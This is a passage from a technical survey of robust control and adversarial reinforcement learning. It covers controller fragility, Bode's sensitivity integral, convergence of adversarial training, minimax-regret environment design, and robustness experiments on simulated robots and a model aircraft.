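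$$\frac{2+c}{k} < m < \frac{2c}{k}$$

Lowering $k$ raises both limits of the stable range of $m$. With $c=3023$, the range is 0.751 to 1.501 at $k=4027$ and 0.998 to 1.995 at $k=3030$. An optimiser that is rewarded only for the upper limit will keep lowering $k$ until the lower limit almost reaches 1, the plant's actual gain. The controller is then also sensitive to small changes in its own coefficients, since reducing every numerator coefficient by 0.2% has the same effect as a 0.2% fall in the plant's gain.

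Mäkilä replied to Keel and Bhattacharyya the following year. He objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, that changing the optimisation criterion would fix the problem, and that changing how the controller is implemented would also fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points in the published exchange, *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998).

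Moreira and Basilio later challenged the measure of fragility as well. Keel and Bhattacharyya had treated the coefficients as one long vector, found the shortest change that destabilised the loop, and divided its length by the length of the vector. This goes badly wrong when the coefficients differ greatly in size. In a controller for an electromagnetic suspension, they range from about 1,500 to about $8\times10^{17}$. The shortest destabilising change alters one of the smallest coefficients by 80% and leaves the rest almost untouched, but dividing by the huge length of the vector makes it look infinitesimal. Moreira and Basilio instead calculated the largest percentage by which all the coefficients can vary at once:

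| Controller | Tolerance, original measure | Tolerance, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-margin example, as published | 0.00002% | 0.04% |
| Gain-margin example, corrected | 0.00009% | 0.14% |
| H-infinity design with frequency weights | 1.16% | 4.34% |
| Electromagnetic suspension | $1.5\times10^{-13}$% | 6.58% |

They also changed the objective in the gain-margin example to penalise falls in gain as well as rises. The resulting H-infinity controller tolerates changes of 14.2% in its coefficients.

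This refutes the most dramatic numbers and the idea that H-infinity optimisation makes controllers fragile in general. The gain-margin example still shows fragility, though less of it, because a tolerance of 0.14% is very small. Moreira and Basilio attribute the fragility to the criterion, as do He, Rao and colleagues in *Fragility and robustness of the control system*. That seems right, but the problem remains. The optimiser met its stated objective but produced a controller that failed just outside it, and fixing this required someone to notice which errors the objective had left out.

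Milder versions of the tradeoff also remain. The controller Moreira and Basilio designed for the same plant, which is optimal against one standard type of plant error, tolerates coefficient changes of 7.69%. A controller that Keel and Bhattacharyya had picked arbitrarily tolerates 11.17%.

### Bode's integral and the waterbed effect

The plant in the gain-margin example is hard to control by any method, and a result that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945 helps to explain why. Let $L$ be the product of the plant's and the controller's transfer functions, and let $S=1/(1+L)$. At each frequency $\omega$, $|S|$ is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance to the output. Feedback suppresses the disturbance where $|S|$ is below 1 and amplifies it where $|S|$ is above 1. For a stable loop in which $L$ is a ratio of polynomials and falls to zero at high frequencies, Emami-Naeini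 and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the extended form of the result as

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_i p_i - \frac{\pi}{2}\lim_{s\to\infty}sL(s)$$

The $p_i$ are the growth rates of the unstable parts of $L$. The last term vanishes if $L$ falls off at least as fast as $1/s^2$. In that case, suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect, and instability increases the amplification required.

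The scalar system avoids this tradeoff because its loop $L=K/(s-1)$ falls off only as fast as $1/s$. The integral is $\pi(1-K/2)$, so a larger $K$ lowers it, and for $K$ above 2 the loop amplifies no frequency at all. But this requires an actuator that responds instantly. If the actuator lags by 0.1 time units, so that $L=K/((s-1)(0.1s+1))$, the integral equals $\pi$ for every value of $K$. The ordinary regulator, with $K=2.414$, then reduces very slow disturbances to 71% of their size and amplifies fast ones by up to 23%. The controller trained against the stronger adversary, with $K=4.449$, reduces very slow disturbances to 29% but amplifies fast ones by up to 34%.

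In principle a designer can spread the amplification thinly over very high frequencies, though Emami-Naeini and de Roover say that the necessary bandwidth is rarely practical. Even that is impossible for a plant with a factor like $s-1$ in its numerator, because a weighted version of the integral then applies, in which high frequencies hardly count. For the plant in the gain-margin example, this implies that every stabilising controller amplifies some frequency at least threefold. A peak of exactly 3 guarantees stability for gains between 0.75 and 1.5 times the modelled value, and Moreira and Basilio's improved controller has a range of 0.751 to 1.498. That range is close to the best this guarantee allows, so extending it much in one direction had to shorten it in the other.

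Controllers that use time delays fall outside the formula's assumptions. Muramatsu (2025), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, analyses one that stores past signals to cancel disturbances that nearly repeat, such as vibration from a rotating part. This controller can suppress wide bands of frequencies without amplifying the others. However, the integral has the same value as the last term of Bode's formula for a loop whose gain falls off as $1/s$, so the lack of amplification seems to be due at least as much to the slow fall-off as to the delays. Muramatsu also assumes a plant with no unstable parts, and finds that amplification can return at some frequencies if the controller's bandwidth is too low.

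### Highly optimized tolerance

Bode's integral is a theorem about linear feedback loops. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle propose a looser account of a similar tradeoff in complex systems, including power grids, computer networks and living cells. They argue that optimising a system for the hazards its designer expects makes it very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected hazards.

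Their example is an idealised forest on a grid. A spark lands at a random site, drawn from a known distribution, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The designer leaves some sites empty as firebreaks so that as many trees as possible survive on average. The optimised forest has small patches where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. If sparks start to land uniformly, they mostly hit the large patches. A single gap in a firebreak also lets the fire through. A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, but it yields much less timber.

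*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a continuous version of the model. In two dimensions the best patch area is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power $-2/3$, so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches are 100 times larger. Suppose half of a forest has 1,000 times as many sparks as the other half. The table compares the optimised layout with one of equal patches that uses the same total length of firebreak. The unit of area is one small patch in the optimised layout.

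| Layout | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, uniform sparks | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for expected sparks | 1.1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Equal patches | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The optimised layout cuts the average fire size to a third when the forecast is right, but makes it fifteen times larger when sparks are uniformly distributed.

The sensitivity depends on optimising average yield. Newman and colleagues made the designer averse to large losses and found that this removed the worst fires with only a small loss of yield. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion and to 0.888 with strong aversion. They conjecture that such forests would also cope better with design flaws and changed spark patterns, and they note that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

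The forest is weak evidence about real systems. Carlson and Doyle say that it is not a realistic model of anything in particular, and the fire sizes that Newman and colleagues derive from it do not match the statistics of real forest fires. It is more useful as a simple case for comparing average-case with worst-case design. An adversary that chose where the spark lands would always hit the largest patch, so training against it would lead to equal patches. The forest would then no longer depend on the spark forecast, but when the forecast is right, average fires would be three times as large as under the average-case design. Fire would still spread through a gap in a firebreak, because an adversary that can only place sparks gives the designer no reason to guard against gaps.

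## Theory of learned adversaries: when training reaches the minimax solution

Adversarial training replaces the exact calculations of robust control with two learners that improve by trial and error, so the guarantees of robust control carry over only if the learners reach the minimax solution or come close to it. Pinto and colleagues introduced a scheme for simulated robots in which the adversary trains for a while against a frozen agent, then the agent trains against the frozen adversary, and the cycle repeats.

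### Taking turns in a game with a known solution

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried this scheme on linear-quadratic games, for which control theory gives a way to calculate the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, each player multiplies the state by a fixed gain, so training only has to find the right gains. Zhang et al. gave both players exact gradients, meaning the direction in which a small change of gain helps most, so a failure could not be due to noisy data.

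Training still failed. In the first example, the starting controller stabilised the machine as long as nothing disturbed it. Once the adversary began to train, the adversary's gain moved steadily towards values that made the machine unstable, even with steps as small as $10^{-10}$. The adversary had no best strategy to converge to against that controller.

Their games run in discrete time, but the scalar system $\dot x = x+u+w$ behaves in the same way. With $\gamma=1.5$ its game has a solution, at $K=4.045$. Suppose the agent uses $u=-Kx$ and the adversary uses $w=Lx$. Starting from $x=1$, the adversary's payoff, which is also the agent's cost, is

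$$J(K,L)=\frac{1+K^2-2.25L^2}{2(K-1-L)}\qquad\text{for } L<K-1$$

At $L=K-1$ the adversary's push cancels the control and the state stops decaying. The payoff's denominator shrinks to zero as $L$ approaches that value, so the payoff grows without limit if the numerator is still positive there, which is the case exactly when the controller's worst-case gain, $\sqrt{1+K^2}/(K-1)$, is above 1.5. The ordinary regulator, with $K=2.414$, has a gain of 1.848, so the adversary's training drives the system to instability before the agent's first update. With $K=3.5$ the gain is 1.456, and the adversary's payoff peaks at 4.273 when $L=1.90$. Any starting $K$ above 3.297 keeps the payoff finite.

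Even from a good starting point, the agent can destabilise the system if it trains too long against a frozen adversary. If the agent starts at $K=8$, the adversary's best reply is $L=2.52$. Against that fixed $L$, the agent's cost falls without limit as $K$ drops towards 3.52, where the system becomes unstable, as in the earlier example of a frozen adversary. Zhang and colleagues found the same failure in a second example, where the starting controller was robust and the adversary converged, but the agent's training then destabilised the system.

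Their remedy is a double loop. The inner loop finds the adversary's best reply to the current controller, the outer loop moves the agent one limited step, and the inner loop starts again. In the scalar system, with a suitable step size, each new $K$ equals the adversary's best payoff against the old one:

| Starting $K$ | Worst-case gain | Full training in turns | Double loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.414 | 1.848 | Unstable in the adversary's first turn | Unstable in the first inner loop |
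| 3.5 | 1.456 | 4.035, 4.045 | 4.273, 4.063, 4.045 |
| 8 | 1.152 | Unstable in the agent's first turn | 5.660, 4.518, 4.111, 4.047 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that the double loop converges to the equilibrium if the starting controller's worst-case gain is below the design bound and the agent's step size is at most $1/(2\|R+B^\top \tilde P B\|)$. Here $R$ is the penalty on control effort, $B$ describes how the control moves the state, and $\tilde P$ is a matrix computed from the adversary's best reply to the starting controller. Every intermediate controller also has a worst-case gain below the bound, so an engineer could stop early and still have a certified controller. The proof assumes that the inner loop finds the adversary's best reply each time.

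The condition on the starting controller is demanding because a controller that meets it already withstands the adversary before adversarial training begins. Training only makes it do so more efficiently. If the starting controller fails the condition, Zhang and colleagues first adjust it to reduce its worst-case gain directly, which requires some way to measure that gain. After this adjustment, even the simple scheme in which the controller and adversary take one step each converged in their first example. In other simulations, simpler schemes usually worked from a good starting controller, but some failed when the adversary took several steps per turn without finishing its optimization.

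Later work relaxes the need for exact calculation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) proves for a closely related problem that the inner loop does not need more and more steps as training goes on, and that small errors at each step leave the final controller close to the best one. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) proves that training converges when the learner has to estimate gradients from sampled runs, and bounds how many samples it needs.

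These theorems cover linear machines, but the instability is a concern for other machines too. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) write in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that, for machines that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. They warn that an adversary of the wrong strength can make training unstable and even leave the agent less robust.

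The double loop can also handle model errors with a known structure, described by the structured singular value $\mu$. In *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021), one step trains the controller against an adversary while the signal scaling is held fixed. The next step tries slightly larger and smaller scalings and moves towards those with a lower worst-case gain. On a simulated pair of masses joined by a spring, with errors of up to 25% in each control input, the method came within 2% of the value a standard method found using the full model. This took about 2,500 controller updates, or 25 minutes on a laptop.

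Keivan and colleagues have no proof that their method converges. The method also needs a simulator that accepts disturbances at the points where model errors enter, so the designer still has to decide where the model might be wrong.

### Games that need a mixture of policies

In a linear-quadratic game, each player can use a single policy at equilibrium (a pure equilibrium). In many other games, at least one player must choose randomly among several policies (a mixed equilibrium). Training that looks for a single best policy for each player may never converge in those games.

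The wind game from the first section is an example. The robot's best reply to a north wind is to lean north. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the robot leans south, the adversary returns to the north wind, and the cycle repeats. Each gait in the cycle has a worst case of 0. The robot never tries "brace", which guarantees 6, because bracing is not the best reply to any one wind.

Vinitsky and colleagues write the two problems as

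$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\;\omega\sim q}\left[h(\theta,\omega)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\theta\min_\omega h(\theta,\omega)$$

where $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the agent's and adversary's policies, $h$ is the agent's score, and $p$ and $q$ are distributions over policies. They point out that researchers mostly want the solution on the left but train for the one on the right.

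Adding randomness to a single adversary's actions does little to close the gap. Adversary networks usually draw a new random action at every step, around an average that depends on the state. The agent can cancel the average if the randomness is small, and if it is large, the pushes mostly cancel each other. Over 100 steps, a wind whose direction is random at each step typically gives about a tenth of the total push of a steady wind. The robot needs to prepare for a steady wind that could come from either side, which such an adversary cannot produce. A single network could produce one if it received a random number at the start of each run and used it to set the wind's direction for the whole run.

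Some games avoid the difficulty by how they divide control. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two games in which the adversary interferes with the agent's actions. In the probabilistic game, the adversary's action $\bar a$ replaces the agent's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step, like an occasional shove to a robot. In the noisy game, the executed action is always the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, which resembles a constant force such as extra weight.

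They prove that the probabilistic game always has an optimal policy for the agent that involves no randomness, while the noisy game may not. A one-step example shows the difference. Let both players choose a number between −1 and 1, let $\alpha=1/2$, and let the agent's reward be the distance from zero of the number carried out:

- In the noisy game, if the agent always picks the same number, the adversary picks its negative, the blend is zero and the reward is zero. If the agent tosses a coin between −1 and 1, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does.
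- In the probabilistic game, the agent can always pick 1. It earns 1 when its own action counts and 0 when the adversary's does, which again averages 0.5.

Only one player's action counts at a time in the probabilistic game, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable.

The probabilistic game also has a training method that provably converges, at least when the states can be listed and every calculation is exact. In each round, the agent finds its best policy against the current adversary, and the adversary then moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best one-step reply. Every round multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most $1-\eta+\eta\delta$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor per step. With $\delta=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$ that is 0.999, so the error is only guaranteed to shrink by 0.1% per round.

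The neural-network version has no such proof, and Tessler and colleagues call it a heuristic. It uses deterministic policies in both games, although the noisy game may need random ones. According to the theory, it should not matter in the probabilistic game which player trains more between the other's updates. In their experiments, however, giving the adversary more updates made the agent worse. They suggest that the agent may have had too few updates, or that training may have settled sooner on a poor solution.

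### What a population of adversaries can repair

Vinitsky and colleagues approximate the mixture by training several adversaries at once and picking one at random for each run. In the wind game, if one adversary sends a north wind and another a south wind, the random pick works like the coin toss in the first section, and the agent learns to brace. If the agent overfits to one adversary, another can gain by attacking from a different direction.

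However, the objective doesn't require the adversaries to push in different directions. A braced robot scores 6 in any wind, so neither adversary loses anything by changing direction. If both drift to the north, leaning north becomes the best reply again. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting networks and noisy gradients to keep the population diverse. Adding adversaries makes it less likely that all of them drift the same way, but each then gets a smaller share of the training runs.

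Each adversary is also equally likely to be drawn. If an equilibrium requires a north wind 70% of the time, two adversaries that each always send the same wind can produce a north wind only 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. Adding more adversaries also doesn't extend the attacker class.

### Impossible tasks and minimax regret

Even a perfect solution is of little use if the adversary can make the task impossible. If the wind game included a hurricane in which every gait scores 0, every gait would have a worst case of 0, and bracing would no longer rank above any other gait under the minimax objective. The adversary could send a hurricane every time, and the robot would have nothing to learn from it.

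Regret avoids this by comparing the agent's score with the best score anyone could achieve in the same conditions. The best achievable score is 10 in each ordinary wind and 0 in the hurricane, which gives these regrets:

| Gait | North wind | South wind | Calm air | Hurricane | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Lean south | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Brace | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
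| Normal gait | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by sending the hurricane, and the robot that minimises its largest regret will brace. The guarantee now limits how far the robot falls short of the best achievable score, but does not guarantee any particular score.

In most tasks nobody knows the best achievable score. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist. Their algorithm, PAIRED, repeats four steps:

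1. The adversary builds an environment, for example by placing the walls and the goal of a maze.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the agent's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the agent learns to reduce it.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the antagonist fails too. If faster solutions get more reward, the adversary does best by building the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the agent cannot. As the agent improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

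Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent minimises its largest regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist cannot do better by changing their policies together. If the equilibrium only means that neither can do better by changing its policy alone, the proof establishes only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is weak.

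They also prove that minimising regret yields an agent that succeeds at every solvable task, provided two conditions hold. A single policy must be able to succeed at all of these tasks, and the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either group. Failing a solvable task then gives a regret at least as large as the gap, while a policy that succeeds at every solvable task always has a smaller regret.

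In the PAIRED maze experiments, an adversary that minimised reward built mazes with unreachable goals. On two difficult mazes designed by a person, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against the reward-minimising adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomization never reached it in either maze. On a simulated hopping robot, the reward-minimising adversary drove the agent's reward to zero once the experimenters stopped limiting the adversary's strength, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

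### Corrections to PAIRED and limits of regret

PAIRED's estimate of regret depends on the antagonist, and the adversary can exploit that. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applied PAIRED to a car-racing game. The adversary settled on simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, and the agent drove badly even on easy tracks.

Their alternative generates environments at random instead of training an adversary, estimates the agent's regret on each, and trains the agent only on those with the highest estimates. On mazes, agents trained this way for 250 million steps did better than PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion. The method also beat PAIRED on 20 racing tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. PAIRED improved when it also replayed high-regret environments, but still did worse than domain randomization on the racing tracks.

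The theory requires the agent to ignore the other random environments. If the agent also learns from them, Jiang and colleagues can show only that its largest regret at equilibrium exceeds the minimum by at most twice the share of random episodes times the range of possible returns. With half the episodes random, that limit equals the whole range and guarantees nothing. Even the better guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and they do not prove that training reaches equilibrium.

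PAIRED's poor results may be partly due to its settings. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED becomes competitive with the best alternatives after careful tuning of its entropy parameter, which controls how much a learner randomises its choices.

The regret estimates are also unreliable. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common ones on 2,500 environments for a simulated robot that navigates with a laser range sensor. The estimates correlated more with the agent's success rate than with how much it had left to learn, so training spent much of its time on environments the agent had already mastered. In settings simple enough to calculate true regret, using it to choose training environments worked well.

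Rutherford and colleagues instead choose environments by the score $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so the score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Agents trained this way beat agents trained with earlier methods in four test domains, including when each agent was evaluated on the environments it did worst on among 10,000 random solvable ones. But the score is zero when the agent always fails in a solvable environment, which is where true regret is greatest. The method therefore has no worst-case guarantee, and a test on random environments can miss a rare failure that a trained adversary would find.

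Training can also fail when regret is computed exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal in one arm, where the agent cannot see which. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. The agent can only guess, so its average reward is 0 and no training can reduce its regret below 1. Solving an ordinary maze in the same collection gives a reward of 0.9, so regret on those mazes is never above 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the others.

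The agent still meets the minimax-regret guarantee, because many policies share the same largest regret and the objective does not distinguish between them. Beukman and colleagues fix the agent's behaviour in the situations it meets in the highest-regret mazes, then repeat the game on the remaining mazes until none are left. Each round keeps the overall guarantee and cannot raise the largest regret among the remaining mazes. In their experiments, the agent kept learning where ordinary regret training had stalled. The method works only if the agent can tell the highest-regret mazes from the rest, because it must act the same way in situations that look the same.

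## Experiments on simulated robots

The convergence proofs cover linear systems and games small enough to solve exactly. Nobody can prove that training reaches the minimax policy for a legged robot, so researchers train a policy in a physics simulator and test it. Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017, and most later experiments try to improve on it or compare adversarial training with domain randomization.

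### An adversary that pushes the robot

RARL's first tests used five simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a three-link swimmer, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper (Hopper) and a two-legged walker (Walker2d). The agent drives the joints, or the cart in the pole task. The adversary pushes the body from outside at points the researchers picked in advance: HalfCheetah's torso and both feet, Hopper's foot, Walker2d's two feet, and the centre of the pole or the swimmer. The agent and the adversary both see the full state at every step.

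Both players are neural networks that start with random parameters. They take turns training, starting with the agent, for 500 iterations on most robots and 100 on the pole.

The designer also sets a limit on the adversary's force. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a higher limit, the agent practises on a smaller, worse share of the situations it could face.

Results in reinforcement learning vary a lot with the random starting point, so Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. With no disturbance at test time, the average reward over the 50 policies was higher with RARL on all four of the harder tasks. The exact figures they give are for the best policy from each method:

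| Body | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Without disturbances, the best RARL policies scored about 1% lower than ordinarily trained ones on two simulated robots and 7% and 8% higher on two others. The gains are odd because ordinary training directly optimizes the undisturbed reward. RARL can score higher on it only if ordinary training stopped short of the optimum. The adversary seems to have helped the search for a good gait, which is useful but not the same as robustness.

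Pinto and colleagues also tested robustness in two other ways. First, they trained a new adversary against each frozen policy, and the RARL policies performed better than the ordinary ones. Second, they changed the torso's mass and the contact friction, which had stayed fixed throughout training. When friction changed, reward fell steeply for ordinary policies and less for RARL policies. When mass and friction changed together, RARL did better in most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

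### Why practice against pushes could help with mass and friction

The argument for this transfer comes from robust control, where an error in the model acts like a disturbance. Suppose that part of the robot has mass $m$ in the simulator and $m+\delta$ in reality. Let $F$ be the total force on it from motors and contacts, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $a$ the part's acceleration. Ignoring rotation, the real part obeys $(m+\delta)a = F + (m+\delta)g$, which rearranges to

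$$ma = F + mg + \delta(g-a)$$

The real part therefore moves exactly as the simulated one would if something pushed it with the extra force $\delta(g-a)$. Extra friction is likewise equivalent to a force at the point of contact that opposes sliding. An agent that withstands every sequence of pushes must also withstand the sequence that imitates a heavier torso or a rougher floor.

This holds only if the adversary can push hard enough on the right part. Hopper's adversary pushes the foot, so it can imitate a change in the foot's friction quite closely. Pinto and colleagues saw something like this when they plotted its forces. While the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity and reduced friction. But it cannot push on the torso, whose mass they changed in the tests, so RARL's advantage with a heavier torso must come from something else, perhaps a steadier gait overall.

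The argument also depends on the agent withstanding every push in the class, but during training the agent faces only the pushes that one adversary learned.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested that assumption by repeating the same adversarial training several times from different random starting points, then making each agent face the adversaries from the other runs. All the adversaries belonged to the same class and had the same strength.

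Agents trained against a single adversary did well against it but very badly when adversaries were swapped between agents. Each agent had learned to counter the habits of one opponent. The reward at the end of training didn't reveal this, because it came from games against the familiar adversary. The swap test is also milder than a test with a new attacker trained against the agent, since the swapped adversaries had never practised against the agent they defeated.

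Agents trained against three adversaries at once mostly kept their reward after the swap. That alone could mean that the three adversaries were weak, so Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the agents on bodies with altered physics. They used Hopper, HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant, with ten training runs for each method. They chose training settings by performance on one set of altered masses and frictions, then measured the final scores on eight held-out tests that gave different parts of the body different friction. The mean rewards on the held-out tests were:

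| Body | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a single adversary nearly doubled Hopper's score on these tests, but slightly lowered it, from 1,182 to 1,094, on the tests used to choose settings. Training against three adversaries raised every robot's score, though HalfCheetah's gains were no larger than the typical spread between results on a single test.

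The Hopper averages combine two very different results. On five of the eight tests, agents trained against three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240, compared with 1,560 to 1,650 for domain randomization. On the other three they scored about 600, only slightly better than the roughly 550 scored by agents that had never faced an adversary, while domain randomization scored roughly 1,700. At least two of these three tests raised the friction of the foot, so the agents may have learned to cope with a foot that slips but not one that grips.

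On Hopper, the held-out score rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then roughly declined through eleven, the most that fit in the computers' memory. Vinitsky and colleagues had expected diminishing returns, because each adversary in a larger group gets less practice and the agent learns less from an undertrained adversary. They did not test whether this caused the decline.

### Why the two papers disagree about a single adversary

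Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from the attacker class. Their adversary added to the agent's motor commands, whereas Pinto and colleagues chose by hand where the adversary's forces acted on each body. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, and Vinitsky and colleagues updated the agent and adversary together instead of in turns.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* offers some evidence on this, because its experiments used RARL's learning algorithm and, as in RARL, let the adversary apply forces at chosen points on the body. The researchers trained ten new adversaries against each finished agent, each from a different starting point. The table gives normalised rewards, where higher is better. "Population" is the method of Vinitsky and colleagues, and "herd" is this paper's method.

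| Body and test | No adversary | One | Population | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

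Training against one adversary helped on Hopper but made little difference on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, even with hand-picked forces. It also did not reproduce the gains in undisturbed reward that Pinto and colleagues found on those two bodies. So the choice of push points is probably not the whole explanation. Another part may be that results with a single adversary are erratic and depend on the details of training.

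The population method halved the undisturbed reward on Walker2d without providing any protection, the clearest case in these experiments of a loss with no benefit. Several results on Walker2d varied by 0.2 to 0.4 between runs, but the population method's undisturbed score varied by only 0.02.

### Training against the worst few of many

In each round, the herd method measures the agent's reward against every adversary in the group and picks the $k$ adversaries against which the reward is lowest. Only those $k$ adversaries learn in that round, and the agent then trains on its average reward against them. The population method averages uniformly over all adversaries, so weak ones dilute the training signal. Training against the single worst adversary could make the agent focus too much on a case that would never occur in reality, such as a helicopter with physically impossible settings.

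As with the population method, the objective does not require the adversaries to differ. If they all found the same worst attack, the average over the worst $k$ would equal the worst case, and the agent would be as cautious as before.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* also presents a theorem as showing that a modest number of sufficiently different adversaries can approximate the worst one. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on the size of such a group, so it does not establish that a small group is enough. A second theorem gives a sufficient number of randomly drawn adversaries, assuming the draws land near the worst attack often enough.

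The empirical case is stronger. Training against the herd gave the best score against new adversaries on all three robots, with no visible loss of reward when the agent was undisturbed. In a follow-up on Hopper, letting every adversary learn in each round made the agent much less robust, which suggests that the choice of which adversaries learn matters, as well as their number. When mass and friction were changed, which the adversaries could not do, training against the herd clearly improved results on Hopper and HalfCheetah and was competitive on Walker2d.

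### Random and adversarial disturbances from the same set

Domain randomization had an advantage over adversarial training in the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues. It trained on the same range of masses and frictions used to choose the settings, and the held-out tests recombined the extremes of the friction range. Adversarial training did not use this information. On Hopper, training against three adversaries still nearly matched domain randomization's average.

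On HalfCheetah, domain randomization did worst, even on the conditions it had trained on. Its agent had specialised in very low friction and did badly elsewhere. Domain randomization maximises average performance, which an agent can raise by doing well in part of the range and neglecting the rest. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the learner also had trouble with the optimisation, since adversarial training beat domain randomization on those training conditions. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead of 0.1 to 0.9, domain randomization became the most robust method, so its robustness depended on a range that a designer had to choose.

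A fairer comparison uses random and adversarial disturbances of the same kinds and within the same limits, so that only the method of choosing them differs. *Keep on Going* (2025) does this for simulated humanoid robots. Its adversarially trained policies walked better than those trained with domain randomization, both with and without disturbances. Learned attacks also exposed weaknesses that random disturbances missed.

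*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a simulated model aircraft with a wingspan of about two metres. The aircraft had to follow figure-eight paths in wind and turbulence. The adversary altered six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments, within limits on how far and how fast they could change, based on data from real flights. For comparison, other controllers trained with random changes within the same limits. All the controllers were tested against an adversary that none of them had faced, which had trained against a different, conventionally designed controller.

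After 500 rounds of training, adversarially trained controllers strayed 4.21 metres from the path on average, compared with 4.94 for those trained on random changes. The largest error in a flight averaged 6.46 metres, compared with 8.81. There were only four controllers of each kind, but even the worst adversarially trained controller did better on this measure, at 6.76 metres, than the best randomly trained one, at 7.25.

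After 100 rounds the ranking was reversed, and adversarial training produced the worst controllers, with an average error of 5.83 metres against 4.76. Marquis and colleagues think these controllers had to face an improving opponent before they had learned to fly well. An engineer with only enough computing power for 100 rounds would therefore have chosen a different method.

The aircraft test uses the same class of attacker as training, so it measures overfitting to one adversary but not robustness to other threats. Marquis and colleagues also did not compare the two kinds of training under random changes, which would have shown how much the protection worsens performance in more ordinary flight. They did test a controller trained adversarially for 1,000 rounds under both random and adversarial changes. Its average error was 2.29 metres with random changes and 2.77 metres with adversarial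 ones, about half that of the conventional controller in each case.

### Disturbances stronger than those in training

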